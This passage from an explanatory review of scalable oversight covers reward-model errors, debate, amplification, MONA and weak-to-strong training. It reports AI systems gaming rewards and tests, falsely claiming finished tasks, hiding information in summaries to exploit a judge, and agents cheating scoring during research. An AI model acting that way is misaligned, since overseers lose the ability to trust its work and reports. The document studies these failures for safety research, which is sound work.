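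The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. They also trained the newer model with the passage withheld from the reward model and cut short for the model being trained, as in the original experiment. Accuracy then stayed close to guessing, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. In the original programming experiment, the experiment's code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

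Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, to reflect how people really evaluate, but their paper doesn't mention it. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but better evidence about a narrower case, in which the model can rarely find the right answer and the judge can't check its answers. The opening calculation predicts trouble in that case, because most of the reward then comes from the judge's mistakes.

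### How well people notice faults

People miss many errors even in work that wasn't optimized for their approval. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training the reviewers helped little. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can easily change without improving the answer.

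AI assistance can make people worse at catching errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared relevant passages with AI-written explanations as aids for people checking AI answers against documents. Both made people more efficient, but the explanations also made them rely more on the answers and notice fewer of the wrong ones. Readers can check an answer against the evidence in a passage, but an explanation may just repeat the answer's mistake more persuasively.

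People might learn from experience which systems to distrust, but perhaps only if they find out the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. The assistant had always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, and their trust did not depend on the assistant's record.

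The tasks were deliberately chosen to be hard for judges. In a preliminary study, people answered only 47% of the questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. But RLHF is meant to work on tasks where the judge couldn't have found the answer, and on such tasks supervisors often don't learn the truth afterwards either. If nobody discovers that the letter program invented regulations, seeing more of its letters won't teach the supervisor to distrust them.

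*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far it changed people's opinions, while the number of accurate claims predicted this less well. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. The participants were discussing politics, not checking work for pay, so a professional reviewer might do better. But the results suggest that a reward based on approval from judges like these would teach a model to add more claims, whether or not they were true.

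The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed. A company could similarly limit the length of the letters it asks a supervisor to judge. This would give her more time to check each claim, though a short letter can still contain an invented regulation.

### Language models as judges

Language models can find many faults that people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real programming projects, counting a bug as found if it was among the reviewer's five main findings. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged, and 64.2% of those that people found only after the merge. Human and AI reviewers together found more bugs than either did alone. These figures leave out bugs that nobody has found, and the AI reviewers did less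 well on large industrial projects.

Model judges also respond to persuasive writing. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten models that judge answers to questions about images. Telling the judges to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with showing them explanations alone. Having them answer the question before judging raised it by 13%. Both instructions worked better for some models than others, so a developer would have to test them on the particular judge.

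Another remedy is to add judges, but this helps less when they make the same mistakes. If a second supervisor also accepted 2% of wrong drafts, and her mistakes were independent of the first's, requiring both to approve would raise the share of approved drafts that are correct from a third to about 96%. If she instead accepted half of the wrong drafts that the first had approved, the share would be only about 50%. Models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that it was worth about two independent votes.

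In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which of a judge's mistakes spread to new questions. They trained two language models, each with 7–8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5.

The model did not learn to exploit a judge's isolated errors on new questions. One artificial judge accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary rule unrelated to their subject. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, so the model had learned which wrong answers the judge would accept. On new questions, the judge accepted only 35–36%, as expected by chance.

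The judge's errors spread to new questions when they affected a whole category. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that one of the models answered correctly. A strict model judge rejected 11 of these answers because it was slightly less confident in them than in the other answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the new questions about such capitals that it had answered correctly before. When the researchers prevented it from responding "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

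To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance edited only the 12 verdicts in a copy of a more lenient judge's decisions. Accepting all 12 answers led the model to refuse 5% of the new questions about former states, while rejecting all 12 led it to refuse 90%. A majority vote of five judges didn't help because most of them had the same doubt, and the two models trained on the vote lost 85% and 95% of the category.

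Most of this loss came from a judge rejecting good answers rather than accepting bad ones, and the models were small. But in the same experiments, a preference for long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs that tested it. A supervisor who occasionally approves a wrong letter by accident may therefore do little lasting damage, but one who always approves long letters, or always rejects those about customs duty, teaches the program a rule it can apply to new letters.

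### Automatic checks and test cheating

Tone and length don't affect test results, but a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the full benchmark has about 34 tests per problem, but the reward used only the two easiest. In one example, the model trained with this reward wrote a program that passed every test the human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

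A faulty test can also reject every correct output, so that only exploits pass. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, for coding tasks that no honest program could complete. By default, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. So when an impossible task gets into the training data, some of the behaviour that RL could reward is dishonest. The two figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest, or how often either model cheats on tasks it can do.

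### How learned cheating can spread

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tests can affect a model's behaviour far outside programming. As Jose and Stastny (2026) describe in *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained with RL on coding tasks with exploitable tests went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and try to undermine human oversight. Emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code follows a similar pattern, but in the RL experiments the models produced the bad examples themselves and the reward reinforced them.

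Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests they had changed to be wrong. The model could pass by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs into its code, and its instructions hinted at how. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end. Its scores on tests of broader misconduct rose as the cheating began, with no such rise in runs where it never learned to cheat.

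The hints and the broken tests made cheating much easier to learn than it would be in a carefully built training set, so we can't infer from the experiment how often the effect occurs in commercial training. But the results support the claim that learning to cheat, rather than RL in general, caused the wider misconduct.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Repairing the tests.** When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes, the model did not learn to cheat and the wider misconduct did not increase.
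- **Inoculation prompting.** They told the model during training that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was acceptable in this case. It still cheated, but its misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found this the most reliable of the remedies they tested.
- **Changing the model's beliefs beforehand.** Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 machine-written documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under challenge, but after RL it behaved worse than models without this preparation. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

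Repairing the tests is the best remedy where possible, because it also stops the false rewards. But developers can repair only the loopholes they know about. Inoculation doesn't require them to find every loophole, but the model may cheat more during training and still doesn't learn to do the task. Inoculation also may not always work, since Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit when they replicated the Anthropic experiment in other models.

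The failure of the documents shows that it is risky to judge a remedy by what a model says. The prepared model's answers about reward hacking would have suggested that the method had worked, but its behaviour after further training showed the opposite. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and bad behaviour, which they were meant to break.

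### Which checks survive training

A check is more likely to stay reliable during training if it depends on evidence that the system can't alter or imitate. A confident tone doesn't affect a proof checker's result. A supervisor can detect an invented regulation by looking it up, but not by only checking that a letter cites something. Yang and colleagues warn that as rewards rely less on independent evidence, they become more vulnerable to poor calibration, shared errors and exploitation.

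A model also has to be able to earn the reward honestly. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true measure of correctness instead of the flawed rewards, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. In the critics' repeat of the question experiment, accuracy also rose once the model and its judge could both read the passage. Developers can make honest success more likely by removing impossible tasks and starting with ones the model sometimes gets right. In the opening example, if 20% of drafts were correct instead of 1%, the share of accepted drafts that were correct would rise from a third to 93%, even if the supervisor's error rate stayed the same.

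The company has to measure the accuracy of the supervisor's verdicts again after training to find out whether it has stayed the same. It could have an accountant check a random sample of approved letters against the full records, and keep the accountant's findings out of the training data. Suppose the accountant finds errors in 10 of 200 approved letters in January and 60 of 200 in June, while the supervisor's approval rate has risen. The supervisor's verdicts are then no longer a safe reward, however accurate they were on the drafts the company used to test her.

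If the company trains the program on the accountant's verdicts instead, the program can begin to learn her blind spots, and somebody else has to check the letters she approves. The company can keep replacing the judge in this way only while there is a better check that it can afford. For a forty-page answer that nobody at the company can verify, there may be no better judge to consult.

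## Changing the task so that people can judge it

Several proposals rearrange the work so that people only have to make judgements they can make well. For example, a supervisor who can't judge a forty-page answer to a regulator may still be able to check one of its calculations, or decide which of two experts is right about a single paragraph.

### Scoring the steps

Outcome supervision scores finished work, while process supervision scores each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) writes the reward for taking action aₕ in situation sₕ as r*(sₕ, aₕ). Process supervision gives the reward for each step, and outcome supervision gives only the total.

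Suppose the letter program calculates a refund in ten steps and gets it wrong. Scoring each step shows where the mistake is, whereas scoring only the outcome shows that there is one. Step scores also reveal mistakes that cancel out and leave the total correct.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that outcome feedback produced correct final answers with relatively little labelling, but that correct reasoning required process feedback or something close to it. It recommends outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

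For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people marked each step of model-written solutions to mathematics problems, and a second model, the verifier, learned to predict their marks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain from this process supervision at about 8% over outcome supervision, which gives each solution a single mark. The first paper also made a smaller comparison, in which a large verifier supplied the marks instead of people. Process supervision did better with every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. It also did better when the large verifier judged the whole solution for outcome supervision, instead of only the final answer being checked. This second test was useful because flawed reasoning often reaches the right answer on these problems, which may make checking only final answers look unusually bad.

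Models trained to score individual steps are now common in research. *VeriGate* (2026) credits them with faster learning but warns that a policy trained directly on their scores can exploit their flaws, a common problem with learned judges. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that it is often unclear whether a single action in the world was correct, so developers estimate this from the outcome of the whole attempt. The paper proposes automatically checking that each step produces the right type of output. Such a check could confirm that a step returned a date, but not that the date came from the right invoice.

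### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Even if the supervisor scores each step sensibly, RL can lead to bad behaviour when it adds the scores up. Suppose the letter program first summarises a complaint, and the supervisor judges its reply against that summary. A faithful summary earns 0.9, but it includes an awkward question, so the reply earns only 0.6. A summary that leaves out the question earns 0.8, and the reply earns 1. The totals are 1.5 and 1.8, so ordinary RL teaches the program to leave out awkward questions.

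Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, because it takes at least two steps that would not have earned the high score separately. Their remedy is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. In situation sᵢ, ordinary RL looks for the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

MONA looks for the action that maximises

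r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where A is a judge's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the action will help later. The summary now earns credit only for how good and useful it looks to the supervisor, so 0.9 beats 0.8. The score for the reply trains only the writing of replies.

Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point with a causal diagram. In ordinary RL, an action affects later situations and, through them, later rewards. All of those rewards count towards the action, so training favours actions that set up a high score later. MONA ignores rewards after the current step when it trains an action, which removes this incentive even if the judge would never have noticed the trick. The program still has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the judge. It might also find a multi-step trick by chance, or have learned one in earlier training.

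The researchers tested MONA in three environments built to encourage reward hacking. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. Ordinary RL and MONA received the same scores and differed only in whether the first step was credited for the second step's score.

In one experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. A second model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The first model then earned reward if its code passed its own tests. With ordinary RL, it learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on tests it had not written.

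**Deciding on loans.** The model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The applicant's nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, and their cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model earned 1 point for making that decision and −1 otherwise, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA averaged roughly that. Ordinary RL scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The model still hid it, so the penalty can't have been the only cause.

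On a grid of 16 squares, an agent had to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would end the game. It could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original researchers' data that ordinary RL ended up doing this 91.5% of the time. MONA never did, and it produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

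A fourth environment, where two models bid in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary RL did not converge on collusion either. The successful tests show that MONA can remove this kind of incentive, but they are too artificial to show how often it would matter in a commercial system.

The judge's estimate also has to be independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each loan summary by the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it, the summaries again contained the hidden nationality. Even a very good forecaster could cause this problem by approving a summary because it will lead to a high score, without asking why it will. Many developers estimate the value of a step from how the attempt turned out, and so lose much of the protection.

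### What MONA gives up

A system trained with MONA can learn a surprising plan only if somebody can see the plan's value beforehand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Training with MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because no judge would have approved it in advance.

An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its teachers. Suppose A correctly predicts how much reward an expert would collect after taking over from the next step. The agent then picks the best action now, assuming the expert does the rest. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert's, whereas a perfect imitator would only equal it. Real estimates contain errors, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. In the box game, quite noisy estimates still worked if the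 agent planned a few steps ahead, but longer planning made hacking more common.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit within one step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Developers therefore have to choose steps short enough for people to judge. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and repairing rewards usually work well enough.

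Heath replaced the perfect approval in the box game with small models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best of these runs, the agent did no hacking, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that rarely completes the task rarely has a chance to cheat. The training was also hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath did find that approval learned from data may be too poor to teach the task.

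### Splitting up a long program

Suppose a supplier delivers a 64,000-line refund program, and the company needs to know whether the program could ever pay the wrong person. No reviewer can understand all the code at once.

Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described in 2018, begins with a model that imitates a person reviewing 64 lines of code. The person then reviews 640 lines by giving each of ten copies of the model a part and combining their answers. A new model learns to imitate the person working with these copies. Ten copies of that model help the person review 6,400 lines, and another round covers the whole program.

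The person still has to decide what to ask and how to combine the answers. This is difficult if the flaw comes from two distant parts of the program that each look correct, because the person has to think of asking what each part assumes about the other.

Errors can also build up. Suppose the person uses answers from ten copies, one wrong answer from a copy makes the combined answer wrong, and each round adds an error rate of 0.1%. If the first model is also wrong 0.1% of the time, the error rate can reach 10 × 0.1% + 0.1% = 1.1% after one round and 11.1% after two. After three, the calculated limit is above 100%, so it is no longer useful. But if the person catches 95% of the copies' mistakes, each round passes on only half of the previous error rate, and the total stays below 0.2%. Amplification therefore depends on people noticing bad answers to the smaller questions. The 2018 experiments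 did not test whether people can do this, because they used simple algorithmic problems with a program in place of the person.

Recursive reward modelling also uses earlier models as helpers, but trains each one with RL on people's judgements instead of by imitation. Leike describes it as a series of levels. On level one, people can judge the work without help. For example, a model might learn to report bugs, earning a reward whenever a reviewer confirms one. On level two, reviewers use this model to help them judge a program too long to check alone. If confirming a bug requires a complicated test, reviewers may need another model to help them judge that test.

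People still decide whether a reported bug is real and how much it matters. But they can confirm only the bugs the assistant reports, so the process is trustworthy only if the absence of a report is good evidence that there is no bug. Leike's main worry is that people won't know when to trust an assistant. It might recognise that a task is too hard for them to check and then disregard what they want. He suggests using further assistants to check some of its work, but he doesn't know how people would reliably tell which level of checking a task needs.

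Unlike imitation, RL may find bugs here that no person would have found, but it also gives every level a reward that a model could learn to exploit.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. One argues that the refund program is safe, and the other argues that there is a flaw in one half of the code. They keep halving the section in dispute. After twelve halvings, it is about 16 of the 64,000 lines, which the person can read.

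People then only have to judge those few lines and why they matter. Training rewards each model for winning, so debate works only if it is easier to expose a false claim than to defend one. The critic must also be able to find the flaw, and the two models must not cooperate.

Some theory supports the proposal. With perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. This class includes all of NP and probably much more. But real debaters are not perfect, and a dishonest one could give a 100-step argument with a single mistake that neither side can locate. An opponent who challenged one step at random would have a 1% chance of finding it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate that avoids this problem, provided that tiny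 changes in the probability of each step wouldn't change the conclusion.

Early experiments with human judges were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people written arguments for opposing answers to hard questions about a long text, with little time to read the text itself. The arguments didn't help people choose the right answer, and neither did adding a round of replies.

Later experiments hid the text from the judge and let the debaters show verified quotations. Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, and judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate. Training the models to be more persuasive also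 made judges more accurate, which is encouraging because a single persuasive adviser can easily mislead people.

In these later experiments, however, the judges mainly lacked information, which a quotation can supply. The reviewer of the refund program has every line of code but lacks the time or skill to understand it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested both situations with weaker language models as judges. Debate helped when the judge couldn't see a relevant text, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

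### Written critiques

A simpler aid is to have one model write critiques, with no opposing model. In OpenAI's experiment with summaries, such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries written by both models and people, including flaws that a person had planted on purpose. Leike described the effect at the time as fairly subtle.

McAleese and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. This is good evidence that models can give the kind of help recursive reward modelling needs, although a critique that correctly identifies some bugs can still make a reviewer too confident that there are no others.

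### Learning the notes instead of the answers

Christiano's 2020 essay "Learning the prior" proposed a method, later known as imitative generalisation, that combines imitation with easier judgements. Suppose the company has reports of which parts of its older programs failed, and wants to predict which parts of the new one will fail. A network trained on the reports might predict failures from an accidental cue, such as a programmer's initials, so its answers about the new program would depend on how it happens to generalise.

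Imitative generalisation instead searches for a set of written notes, z, that would help people predict the old failures. It looks for the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where P(z) is how plausible people find the notes, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that people who have read them give to the actual result yᵢ for part xᵢ. People then use the best notes to answer questions about the new program, and a model learns to imitate their answers.

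Suppose people give a probability of 1 in 100 to the note "code that converts currencies fails more often", and 1 in a million to a note attributing failures to file names that begin with a vowel. They give each actual result a probability of 80% using the currency note and 82% using the vowel note. After 100 reports, the currency note has the higher score, −26.9 against −33.7. After 400 equally favourable reports, the vowel note would be slightly ahead, and people would have to take it seriously.

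People still judge how plausible the notes are and what they imply about the new program. This is easier than predicting failures unaided, but only if people can understand the notes. A full account of what a powerful model knows might run to millions of pages, and people would then need amplification or debate to use it. The search could also find notes that fit every old report but mislead readers about the new program, because the formula covers only the old reports.

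### Putting the parts back together

Bowkis and colleagues point out that some smaller questions will still require judgement. A reviewer might have to decide how much it matters that the refund program's tests used last year's exchange rates, and experts might disagree. The original proposals for amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate assume that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. Splitting up the work still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established how often this is true of alignment research. Choosing better judges or giving them clearer displays may also help, though Bowkis and colleagues doubt this would be enough.

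Correct answers to the parts can also combine into a wrong answer about the whole. Suppose the refund program pays the wrong person only when three settings are all on, and each is on half the time. Reviewers examine every pair of settings and correctly find no correlation. If all three settings were independent, they would all be on 12.5% of the time. But if the third is on exactly when the first two are both on or both off, every pair is still uncorrelated and all three are on 25% of the time.

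Evidence about an AI's safety can have hidden connections of this kind, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods don't handle them satisfactorily. Debate, for example, treats a claim as the conclusion of a chain of deductions, whereas assessing safety means weighing many uncertain findings that may share an assumption. They suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies, scored by how well another AI can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have fewer results to combine, but a mistaken assumption behind all the original studies could survive in the condensed ones.

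## Training on easily judged tasks and relying on transfer

A developer can also leave the hard task out of training. The company could train the letter program on one-page replies, which its accountant can check completely, and then have it write the forty-page answer to the regulator. Nobody scores long answers during training, so a scorer's mistakes can't reward a bad one. The company relies on the program to apply what it learned from short letters to long ones.

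The program's skill has to carry over, because a long answer needs the same reading of rules and the same arithmetic, kept consistent over many more pages. Its intention to do the task well also has to carry over. "Intention" here means only a tendency, produced by training, to get things right rather than to write whatever the accountant would approve. If she catches every mistake in a short letter, both tendencies earn the same reward, so a perfect record on short letters can't distinguish them. They lead to different results on the long answer, where she would miss some mistakes.

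A model's tendencies can transfer between tasks. Models that learned to cheat on coding tests also misbehaved outside programming, and honest habits might spread in the same way. But most transfer experiments have measured only skill.

### From easy questions to hard ones

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave language models easy examples, hard examples or none, and tested them all on hard questions. Suppose a model gets 50% of college questions right with no examples, 60% with college examples and 58% with school examples. The school examples then provide 8 of the 10 percentage points gained from college examples, or 80%. Across science questions, trivia and arithmetic problems, easy examples usually provided between 70% and 100% of the gain from hard examples.

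The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Easy examples could also work better than hard ones when experts often mislabelled the hard ones. In one test, easy examples worked better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

As few as ten examples were enough, so the models can't have learned much college science from them. Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out knowledge that the models already had from pre-training. If so, the results are encouraging for tasks a model already knows how to do, but they provide little evidence about teaching it new ones.

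Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether the ability to judge solutions carries over from easy problems to hard ones. They used competition mathematics problems with five difficulty levels and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. They trained an evaluator on solutions to the easy problems to judge whether each step and the final answer were correct, then used it to score solutions at every level. A 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% of the test problems right when its answers were chosen by a vote among 1,024 attempts, weighted by the evaluator's scores. Simple majority votes among 256 attempts got 43–46%. In some cases, RL against an evaluator trained on easy problems beat training on the full range of problems with known answers.

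This probably worked because a step of algebra looks much the same in a hard problem as in an easy one. A research plan, however, doesn't break down into steps that a reviewer has already learned to grade.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had answered them, and divided each dataset into ten levels. They fine-tuned models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones, and sometimes a model did worse than it had without fine-tuning.

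The disagreement may arise partly because the studies define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or answer length, were mostly only weakly related to how difficult questions were for models. The earlier study by Hase and colleagues used mostly human measures, so some of its "hard" questions may not have been much harder for the models. However, it found similar results with a model-based measure.

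The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. On planning problems, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy cases improved performance on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and that a form of RL worked best. Models had more difficulty transferring a procedure from one representation to another. This is a concern for the proposal because tasks that people can judge may differ from tasks they can't in kind as well as in difficulty.

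### From a weak teacher to a strong student

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related problem, in which the teacher is unreliable on the questions that matter. They had a small model label examples and trained a larger model on those labels. The small model stood in for people and the larger one for a future AI. The researchers knew the true answers, so they could check whether the student did better than its teacher. It usually did, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation.

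Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right. The student gets 72% after training on the teacher's labels, and would get 80% after training on the true answers. The PGR is

(72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6.

This number can overstate how much the teacher's labels helped. If the student would have scored 70% without training, the labels raised its score by only two points, to 72%. Hase and colleagues therefore used the untrained model's score as the baseline. With that baseline, the result would be (72 − 70) / (80 − 70), or 0.2.

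A capable student might also learn to reproduce its teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher marks 100 statements as true or false and gets 10 wrong. A student that assigns the correct mark a 90% probability on each statement gives this set of marks a probability of about 1 in 130 trillion, while a student that can predict the teacher exactly gives it a probability of 1. Training therefore strongly favours predicting the teacher, if the student can do so. A small model's mistakes may be hard to predict, but language models are trained on a great deal of human writing and may predict human mistakes very well. Experiments with small models as teachers could therefore make the problem look easier than it will be with human teachers.

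### AI agents work on the problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong student model from a weak teacher. The teacher had half a billion parameters, the student had four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

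One of the agents' simpler methods, with a PGR of 0.75, treats a teacher's label as more reliable when examples with similar internal representations in the student have the same label. It then trains the student on the half of the examples with the most reliable labels. Like many of the agents' methods, it uses what the student has already learned to correct for the teacher's mistakes.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 for judging mathematics and 0.47 for judging code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code, because it relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish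 from noise.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. They also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One agent found the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. Other agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected.

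Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score. It hopes better methods of this kind could later train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as deciding the scope of a research project. Nobody could calculate a PGR for that work without knowing the right answers, so the methods would also have to transfer.

### Whether enough variety solves the problem

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects RL on many different tasks to carry over to tasks without automatic checks. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared RL with the history of pre-training. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of mostly literary text and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to do things it had not been specifically trained to do, such as continuing a list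 of house sizes and prices. Amodei thinks RL is broadening in the same way, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

He said that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't. He still had some doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel, but he was almost certain that there was a reliable path to these as well.

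Patel (2025) had been more sceptical a few months earlier in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were building practice tasks to teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, and Patel argued that this approach is doomed if AI is really close to learning as people do. Amodei replied in the interview that the aim is for models to learn something general from many tasks, not to cover every skill.

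Bowkis and colleagues question the evidence for such transfer. Models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people can judge writing reliably, and developers have trained models directly on those judgements or on models' critiques of their own work. That training explains the improvement more simply than transfer from mathematics and code does. A clearer test would be to train a model with RL only on tasks with automatic checks and compare its writing before and after.

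Amodei's argument is mainly about skill. Even if he is right, a model could become excellent at planning research and still present the plan in whatever way reviewers find most convincing.

### Alignment research as a test case

AI safety research ranges from work that is easy to judge to work that is very hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues base their account of how to automate this research on plans by Joe Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike. One argument for such plans is that developers should start with research they can check by experiment or proof, then use it to learn how to judge the rest. The hard-to-judge work includes choosing research agendas, defining concepts such as honesty, and deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe to use.

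Researchers can use experiments to study many questions about how to judge this harder work. For instance, they can insert a deliberate error into a philosophical argument and test whether an AI helps people find it. They can train a model on easy problems, test it on slightly harder ones, and gradually learn how its behaviour changes. They can also examine a network's internal activity. If AI did all this work quickly, people might learn a lot about which AI judgements to trust before having to rely on them. Developers also want AI to do biology and physics, so they have commercial reasons to solve many of the same problems.

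Critics reply that the division isn't sharp, because ordinary experiments also depend on concepts. A test for honesty might give the same result every time and still measure only whether the model recognises tests. An AI might point out this flaw, but, as with bugs, the absence of a report doesn't show that nothing is wrong. Supporters answer that what matters is whether evidence can settle a question, however much thought went into asking it. But the plan also assumes that the AI isn't deliberately misleading the researchers. If it were, it could behave well in exactly the experiments they use to decide whether to trust it.

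Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the easily judged part of this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and helping with disguised harmful requests, and for each one picked a small open model that showed it. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor.

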